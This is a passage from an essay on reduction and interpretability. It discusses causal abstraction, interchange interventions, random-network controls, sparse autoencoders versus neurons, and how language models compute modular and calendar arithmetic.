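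They removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. It would be a mistake to call any of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", because they belong to simple components, such as circuits for adding, and have no special connection with the game.

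Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A search for the main patterns in the chip's overall activity did pick out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But no method revealed what engineering students learn, that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using adders built from logic gates.

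Engineers can explain the chip all the way down to its transistors, so it isn't an example of irreducibility. It does show that a complete record of the lower-level facts is not by itself an explanation, even a lower-level one. Jonas and Kording also gave the methods a hard task, because they simulated only the start of each game. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also think someone who understood binary numbers and could control a circuit's inputs might be able to find an adder, because it helps to know at the higher level what one is looking for. They proposed using such chips to test new methods, and a 2026 benchmark includes this chip.

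### How far the precedents carry over

AI models resemble the chip in that researchers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. But Jonas and Kording could check their results against what engineers already knew about the chip, whereas nobody has a correct diagram of a brain or a trained network.

Kitcher imagines atoms somewhere in space coming together by chance in the structure of a fruit fly's gene for white eyes. He suspects that the result wouldn't count as a fruit fly gene because it has the wrong history. Philosophers who deny that Swampman has thoughts make the same kind of claim about mental content. If even "gene" depends partly on history, then a notion can depend on history and still be scientific, but it can't be defined by present structure alone.

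Universality carries over less well. Renormalization works for magnets because their parts are alike and most differences of detail fade when we average over large blocks. What a brain or a trained network has learned depends on differences between its connections, so averaging over blocks of neurons would probably destroy most of it. A magnet also has nothing like content, since it isn't about anything and can't make a mistake. The numbers in the chip do have content, but engineers decided what they stand for. So these cases are better evidence about whether explanations reduce than about whether meaning does.

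A lower-level explanation of something that people clearly count as understanding, such as a pupil's grasp of addition, should move defenders of autonomy if it meets two conditions. It must predict how the pupil copes with new kinds of problem, including which ones the pupil gets wrong, and explain why learners with different mechanisms show the same abilities. Reductionists should be moved by a regularity shared by very different systems that nobody could explain from below, even with full knowledge of how each system works. For example, people and AI models might make the same unusual mistakes in arithmetic for no reason that anyone could find in their mechanisms, their training or the task itself. The regularity would have to stay unexplained for a long time to count for much, because physicists had measured the shared exponents for years before anybody could derive them.

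## How to tell a real mapping between levels from an empty one

To explain how a pupil or a network adds in terms of lower-level states, we have to say which of those states correspond to which steps of the addition. Such correspondences are easy to invent. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle wrote that by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim about ordinary objects such as rocks. If any object can be mapped onto any computation, we learn nothing about a brain by finding a mapping between it and a procedure.

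### A rock that adds

A pocket calculator adding 6 and 7 in binary works through three columns and then shows 1101. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 °C to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. If we map the first three temperatures to the three columns and the fourth to the answer, then under this mapping the rock has carried out the addition step by step. We could map the same temperatures to any other four-step calculation. Putnam's proof relies on the idea that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same state twice, so there is always an unused state for the next step. If the calculation returns to an earlier step, we map that step to "this state or that one".

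David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a mapping must also hold for states that the system could have been in but wasn't. If somebody had typed 6 + 1, the calculator would have gone through different steps and shown 111, but the rock would have warmed up exactly as before. Whoever labeled the rock's states did all the adding, because they had to work out 6 + 7 to choose the labels.

Chalmers saw that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose, roughly, that a system gives the right answers and also has a part that records every input. Each sequence of inputs then leaves the system in a different state, and we can label those states with the steps of any procedure that gives the same answers. The labels will be correct whatever anyone types. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to respect the structure of each step. A step in column addition involves a digit and a carry, and each must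 correspond to a separate part of the system. In the calculator, the carry has its own wire. If an engineer forces the carry wire from the first column high while the calculator adds 1 + 0, it will show 3, the answer a pupil would get by mistakenly carrying a 1.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction is an exact version of this idea. It relates two descriptions of a system, both of which specify what happens when somebody intervenes. An abstraction map translates lower-level states into higher-level ones, and this settles which higher-level intervention matches a given lower-level one. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call the two translations the state map, τ, and the intervention map, ω. The higher-level description is a causal abstraction of the lower-level one if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

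τ(lower-level result of *i*) = higher-level result of ω(*i*)

We can intervene on the parts and then translate the result to the higher level, or translate the intervention first and then work out its result at that level. The two routes must give the same result or, in mathematical terms, they must commute.

We can map the voltages in an AND gate to logical values by counting anything above 2 volts as high and anything else as low. Say both inputs are at 3 volts, so the output is high, and an engineer then forces one input down to 0.4 volts. One way to find the new output is to let the circuit run, measure 0.1 volts at the output, and translate that as low. Another is to translate the intervention as "set one input to low" and apply the rule for AND gates, which also gives low. The two results have to agree whichever voltage we use to set an input to low or high. If the transistors switch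 at 2.5 volts, forcing one input to 2.2 volts makes the output low. But we count 2.2 volts as high, so the rule for AND gates gives a high output. The map is then wrong, and we can fix it by moving the boundary to 2.5 volts.

The map does the job of Nagel's bridge laws, but it must preserve the results of interventions between the levels. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how to map a network to an algorithm in three steps. We leave out the neurons that match nothing in the algorithm, treat each remaining group of neurons as one variable, and assign each possible combination of the group's activations to one of that variable's values.

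### Which two numbers come first?

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test such a map on a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The network might first compute *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or it might first compute *b* + *c* and then add *a*. Both methods give the right total for every input, so we can't choose between these hypotheses by looking at the network's answers.

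An interchange intervention can tell them apart. We run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the numbers in the part we think holds the intermediate sum. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that part with the recorded numbers. If the part holds *a* + *b*, it now contains 9 instead of 3, and the network adds the 3 from the current input and outputs 12. If the part holds *b* + *c*, it now contains 12 instead of 5, and the network adds 1 and outputs 13. An output of 6 would suggest that the part has no influence on the total, and an output of 16 would suggest that it already holds the total.

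One swap is not enough, because a network that begins with *a* + *c* would also answer 13 (4 + 7 + 2). If we take the recorded numbers from (4, 6, 8) instead, the three hypotheses predict different answers: 13 for *a* + *b*, 15 for *b* + *c* and 14 for *a* + *c*. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

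*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Each layer may hold the three separate numbers, the sum of any one of the three pairs, or the total, which makes five hypotheses per layer. Different hypotheses may fit different layers, because later layers are further along in computing the sum.

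If we could only read *a* + *b* out of a layer, that would be weaker evidence, because we could calculate the sum from any layer that holds the three numbers separately, even if the network never calculates it.

### When the map does the work

An intermediate sum may lie along a direction in a layer's space instead of in particular neurons. Researchers therefore often train the map so that the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. They usually allow only linear maps, which in practice rotate the space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be linear, and in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when non-linear maps are allowed.

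They proved that if a network solves a task, then *any* algorithm for that task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values from real inputs. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that the algorithm's steps fit the order in which the network computes. Every layer must keep all the information about the input and, for each answer, have some state that produces it. They consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks.

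The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. If each triple of numbers leaves a layer in a different state, a complicated enough map can recover the triple from that state and put *a* + *b* in one slot and *c* in another. After we swap the contents of the first slot, the map can convert the result back into a state that makes the network give the answer we predicted. Another map can do the same for *b* + *c*. Chalmers noticed something similar about systems that record their inputs. His remedy, a separate part for each variable, doesn't help here because the map can mix all the neurons together before dividing them into parts.

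The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for maps on two tasks. In the first, a small network is given four items and has to classify whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm's score fell substantially in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network does the computation. But with non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the algorithm scored more than 80% with the most complex map. Another algorithm, which copies the first item and computes the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex map was too small.

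The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A model reads text such as "Anna and Ben were at the market. Ben gave a coin to" and must continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly.

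An untrained model can't identify whom Ben gave the coin to. The map supplied the missing ability, because it was itself a neural network trained on examples of the right answers. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low, so it had apparently memorized facts about particular names.

Testing a map on new cases is therefore useful but not sufficient. A large enough map could learn a general method and apply it to new names, and we would still be studying the map instead of the model. This is less of a concern with linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their score roughly followed the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't justify that formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher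 than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. There is also good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Strict limits on the map may hide real structure, but loose limits let us find structure that isn't there.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

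In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 places and accept any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance, we should expect about 50 false discoveries.

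*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about networks. In one demonstration, an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, but these correlations would disappear under a proper correction for the number of tests. A simple classifier that read the model's activity could also tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss as luck, and probably arises because even a random network turns different words into different numbers. A word like "dreadful" therefore leaves a trace that a classifier can learn to recognize, although the network itself doesn't use it.

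Other methods have the same problem. Pictures that highlight which parts of an image influenced a network's output can look just as convincing after someone randomizes the network's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for the scores that researchers compute automatically to judge how interpretable a network's features are.

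The obvious remedy is to run every analysis on untrained copies of the network, with random weights, as well. If the method scores higher on the trained network than on all of 20 untrained copies, the probability that this is luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This check takes little compute, and it would have exposed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps. But even if the untrained copies score low, other explanations of the trained network may also fit.

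### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

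They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible selection of neurons and connections and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, keeping any interpretation that fitted the neuron's activity. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

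They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave the predicted results every time. Both algorithms had perfect mappings to the network, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

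Some of this variety is less worrying than it sounds. A circuit that can compute XOR when we delete everything else needn't be what produces the answer in the complete network, because several parts may each be able to compute it alone. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from random noise the experimenters added), so few different swaps are possible, and wrong hypotheses can easily pass them all. With three whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and far more chances to catch a mistake.

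Still, researchers were using these tests, and explanations that contradict one another passed them with perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues pointed out that interchange intervention accuracy is only a partial version of causal abstraction, because it doesn't account for the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out.

### Ten systems with known answers

We can check which tests work by trying them on systems whose correct explanations we already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026). Five come from physics: a simulated gas, two cases of spreading heat, the Ising model of a magnet, and a circuit of transistors that act as logic gates. The others are a population of predators and prey, a network of genes, a logic circuit, the games-console chip that Jonas and Kording had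 studied, and a small network in the style of a language model, compiled from a known sorting program.

For each system, they wrote down the lower-level description, the accepted higher-level one and the abstraction map between them. They also made wrong versions by altering the explanation, the map or the conditions under which it applies. They then applied more than thirty metrics, each rescaled to give an error between 0 and 1. A good metric should give at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a wrong one.

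Some of the metrics measure only whether the explanation predicts the system's outputs. Others measure whether the outputs change with the inputs as the explanation predicts, or whether we can read the explanation's variables out of the system's internal states. Only the causal metrics, which compare the results of interventions inside the system, reliably separated correct explanations from wrong ones.

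Six further experiments show why. In each, the wrong explanation matches the system when it runs normally, or differs from it only under particular interventions.

| Failure | What the system does | What the wrong explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Final numbers of prey also depend on a resource | Only the initial numbers of predators and prey matter |
| Backup path | *y* is 1 if *m* is 1, or if *a* and *b* differ | *y* = *m*, and *a* and *b* are irrelevant |
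| Wrong intermediate value | *m* = 2*x* and *z* = *m* + 3 | *m* = 3*x* and *z* = ⅔*m* + 3 |
| False go-between | *x* affects *y* directly: *y* = 3*x* + 2 | *x* affects *y* through *m* = 2*x* + 1: *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 |
| Unused states | *m* could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 but is only ever 0 or 2; *y* is 1 if *m* is at least 2 | *y* is 1 if *m* is at least 1 |
| Missing link | *x* affects *y* through *m* = 2*x* + 1: *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | *x* affects *y* directly: *y* = 3*x* + 2 |

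None of the non-causal metrics detected these failures consistently. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two, the false go-between and the unused states. A new metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It is the average difference between what the explanation predicts and what the system does over many random interventions, often on several variables at once. Some of the interventions also overwrite the parts that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

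The backup path shows why this matters. Normally, *a* and *b* are both 0, so *y* equals *m* whether we set *m* to 0 or 1. But if we set *a* to 1 and leave *b* at 0, *y* becomes 1 whatever *m* is. When Méloux and colleagues left out this kind of disturbance, their metric missed both the backup path and the hidden influence, but still detected the other four.

Interchange interventions don't reveal the wrong intermediate value. If *x* is 2, the system has *m* = 4 and the explanation has *m* = 6, but both give *z* = 7. If we replace each *m* with its value from a run with *x* = 5, both give *z* = 13. If we set *m* directly to 6, however, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. The explanation fails here because the stated map treats the two values of *m* as the same number. If the map instead made the explanation's *m* one and a half times the system's, the explanation would be correct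 for every intervention, just as a law of physics stays correct when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. So we can't judge whether an explanation is right until we've specified what its variables correspond to.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations, although the gas needed more. The number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network. If an explanation is wrong in one case in a hundred, we need about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

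Méloux and colleagues also proved that when two mappings are combined, the error of the combined map is at most the sum of their errors. This bears on Oppenheim and Putnam's hope that one reduction can build on another. For example, if we map transistors to gates with an average error of 0.02, and gates to the chip's instructions with an average error of 0.03, the combined map from transistors to instructions has an average error of at most 0.05. The result assumes a particular way of measuring the error, and that the interventions we try at the different levels match up.

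Most of the ten systems provide no evidence for disturbing the parts a map leaves out, because their maps cover everything. The evidence comes only from the logic circuit, the gene network and the six special experiments, and the same researchers designed both those experiments and the metric that passed them. The results show that a test without such disturbances can miss serious mistakes, but they leave open how well the new metric would do on failures devised by someone else.

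The metric doesn't solve the problem of Putnam's rock either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates an explanation together with a given map, and that someone could make the map complicated enough to pass. They require each lower-level part to belong to at most one higher-level variable, and they intervene on several variables at once. These measures make this harder but don't rule it out.

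### A checklist

Anyone who claims to have found a procedure in a brain or a network should be able to answer six questions:

1. *Vocabulary.* What are the higher-level variables, and did anyone define them using the result they are supposed to explain?
2. *Map.* Which lower-level states correspond to which values, and what kinds of map were allowed?
3. *Interventions.* Do changes to the parts have the results that the explanation predicts?
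4. *Parts left out.* Does disturbing them leave the results as they were?
5. *Scope.* For which inputs and interventions does the claim hold, and how certain is it?
6. *Simplicity.* Is there an equally good explanation that is simpler, or one that is just as simple?

Few dispute that the vocabulary must be stated, and Oppenheim and Putnam had already ruled out lower-level terms invented for the purpose. Interventions are also widely accepted as the right test for claims about how a system works, though a description of what a network outputs doesn't require them. But Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus on which of several related definitions of causal abstraction suits which situation.

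Researchers often fail to state the scope of their claims. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that a score depends on which interventions we sample. An explanation that holds when we swap a tenth of its variables at a time may fail when we swap half of them. We also can't tell from a single score how uncertain it is. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, if we fix the number of interventions in advance, we need 738 to be 95% sure that the measured accuracy is within five percentage points of the true one. Scope matters for Kripke's sceptic too. If we test an adding network only on numbers from 1 to 10, we can't tell whether it computes plus or quus, even from perfect results.

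Most people would agree that an explanation shouldn't leave out anything that affects the result, but it is hard to decide how strongly to disturb the left-out parts when testing for this. Large random changes to those parts can put the network into states that would never otherwise occur, and its answers may then change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the experiment on unused states, the extra disturbances sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation, which made the wrong one harder to pick out.

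The deepest disagreement is about which maps to allow. Some limit is necessary, because without one the commuting condition excludes almost nothing, but nobody has shown that linear maps are the right limit for every network. Still, a map that needs eight layers of its own to find a one-step algorithm should make us suspicious. For now, it seems best to choose the kind of map before looking at the results, use the simplest kind that works, and check it on new cases and on untrained networks.

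Simplicity helps to exclude such maps. Most of us would reject the rock's map because its list of labels is as long as the calculation. Simplicity is less help in choosing between the explanations that remain. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate in their small networks, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. Sometimes the explanations are equally simple. If a network contains two identical parts, either of which could do the job, we can't use simplicity to choose which one to name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report every explanation that fits.

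## Whether a neural network has one correct lower-level description

Nobody disputes a trained network's neuron-level description, but researchers explain what the network does using a much shorter description in terms of features and circuits. If equally careful researchers can arrive at different features, or at different circuits for the same behaviour, anyone who hopes to reduce understanding to that level has to say which ones they mean. Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations in networks of a few neurons, but it is less clear whether the same holds for the models people use.

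### Why researchers left neurons

Neurons were the obvious units to start with because their boundaries are clear. But many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls a 2023 study in which a rater scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

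The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. However, a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, and so does a cat next to some bread, so the scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. In September 2022, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which used very small networks to study how polysemantic neurons arise.

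If networks work like this, researchers have to recover the combinations before they can interpret anything. They began to do so with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of numbers *x* that a layer outputs and rebuilds it from a stock of learned directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a fixed starting point. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt numbers and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. As a result, most of the *f*s are zero for any particular text, and people can often recognise what the others stand for.

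Researchers have to choose how many features a sparse autoencoder uses to describe a network's activations. Some researchers hoped that a large enough set would reveal the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features made the reconstructed activations more accurate, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made them less accurate because they repeated information that the smaller autoencoder had already divided up in another way.

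An imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes shows why the division changes with the autoencoder's size. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and describe it with a single "blue square" feature. Training favours the combinations because it penalises using many features at once. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They were unsure whether networks have any set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible, and they advised researchers to choose the autoencoder size that suits the task.

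This is awkward for a reduction to features, because the reduction would change whenever somebody trained a bigger autoencoder. Features still aren't arbitrary, since all the autoencoders describe the same numbers and we can partly translate between them. Features from large autoencoders tend to break down into features like those from small ones. But anyone who uses features in an explanation has to say which autoencoder they came from.

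### The return to neurons

A neural network computes each neuron's output separately, so neurons are units of the calculation itself, and researchers don't have to choose them. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do.

Cammarata argues in an October essay that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated things together, but neurons in Cammarata's smaller versions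 covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron represented cars in general, while a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

A neuron's output in the language model Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what we count as one thing. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop can see one job that grew, but someone who saw only the finished network might count two. Philosophers had the same trouble with pain, where the number of kinds depends on how finely we sort.

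In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The experts chosen in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 most active and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by just 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some do have unrelated functions.

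They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. In a fairly easy test, another model used only the description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its output with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired.

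Whether a neuron has a single function also depends on whether we look at what makes it fire or at what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the answer "John" (the program is John the Ripper). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. However, neurons aren't the best unit for every purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples.

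*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published at the end of November, applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token if its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts, though inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this for the model that Goodfire used.

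These results suggest that large models aren't simple, but each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one clear function, so the results aren't evidence against using neurons as the units of description. They do limit what a neuron-level description can explain. A list of 286,000 functions for every token would be about as unhelpful as the complete record of the games-console chip's transistors. Shortening the list requires grouping the neurons, and different researchers may again choose different groups.

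### Adding on a clock face

Even if researchers agreed on the units, they could disagree about what procedure the units carry out. The most closely studied example is modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero at some number, as hours do at twelve. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to do it. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. Because a full turn leads back to the same angle, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract twelve.

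It does have to turn the angle back into a number, and this is harder. Suppose that there are 59 numbers on the circle, and that the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.994. The network's solution is to use several circles at once. On a second circle, for example, each number might be 17 places further round than the one before, which puts neighbours far apart:

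| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One place away | 0.994 | −0.237 | 0.757 |
| Seven places away | 0.735 | 0.994 | 1.729 |

The neighbours are now well behind, and the closest rivals are seven places away. More circles would put those further behind too.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described a second procedure, in which the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3 o'clock, and their midpoint is in the direction of 7½. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3 o'clock, but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, 1½. If we cut the clock face like a pizza, each answer corresponds to two opposite slices, and the network has to work out which pair of slices the midpoint is in. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, because their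 midpoint is the centre of the pizza, so the network needs another circle for those.

To add angles, a network must multiply, because cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. The pizza procedure needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to compute with neurons that replace negative totals with zero. The procedure a network learned seemed to depend on its design and training, and some networks appeared to use both. This looked like a clear case of multiple realization, sometimes within a single network.

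Later work has weakened the example. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and several other proposed procedures are all versions of one scheme, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Each of the network's circles similarly narrows the answer down to an approximate group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every group.

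On this account, the clock and the pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the scheme, much as two programmers can write the same algorithm differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same team, questioned whether even that difference is real. They downloaded a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that the earlier researchers had trained, took the neurons that belong to one circle, and plotted their inputs for every pair of numbers. Both networks produced the same flat disc, which is what the pizza procedure predicts. The team concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They did find a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, in a network that receives its two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations together. The disc is a flattened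 version of that surface.

Studies repeatedly find similar shapes in neural networks' representations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which the representations of the numbers formed a circle. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) suggests a reason. If a network learns that the order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, its representations of them should form a closed loop. This supports Block's Disney Principle, that there are a limited number of ways to build something that does a given job.

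### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

Those networks were small and learned only modular addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model that represents the months in a circle. When asked what month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle as one might expect.

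Feucht and colleagues showed this with interchange interventions. When they put internal values from a run on "6 + 8 =" into a run on a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they instead put values from "six months after August" into a run on an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because it doesn't keep track of hundreds when it adds months. A circle of twelve couldn't have produced this result, because 2 and 14 are at the same place on it.

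Most of the computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues switched these off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the *other* neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, which use circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model is more likely to answer with a number next to the correct one. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

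*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found many of the same neurons with a simpler method, which ranks neurons by an estimate of how much each affects the model's answer and does not look for sums. The top 40 neurons included 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for weekdays.

The adder also helps explain the model's mistakes. The model often goes wrong when the answer falls in a later year. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it gives the wrong month, but values from that run can make it complete a sum with 30, the correct total of 10 (for October) and 20. Interventions that used month questions the model had got wrong produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result into a month. Feucht and colleagues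 haven't explained how the conversion works, and they warn that other models may not have the same adder.

### Different circuits for one task

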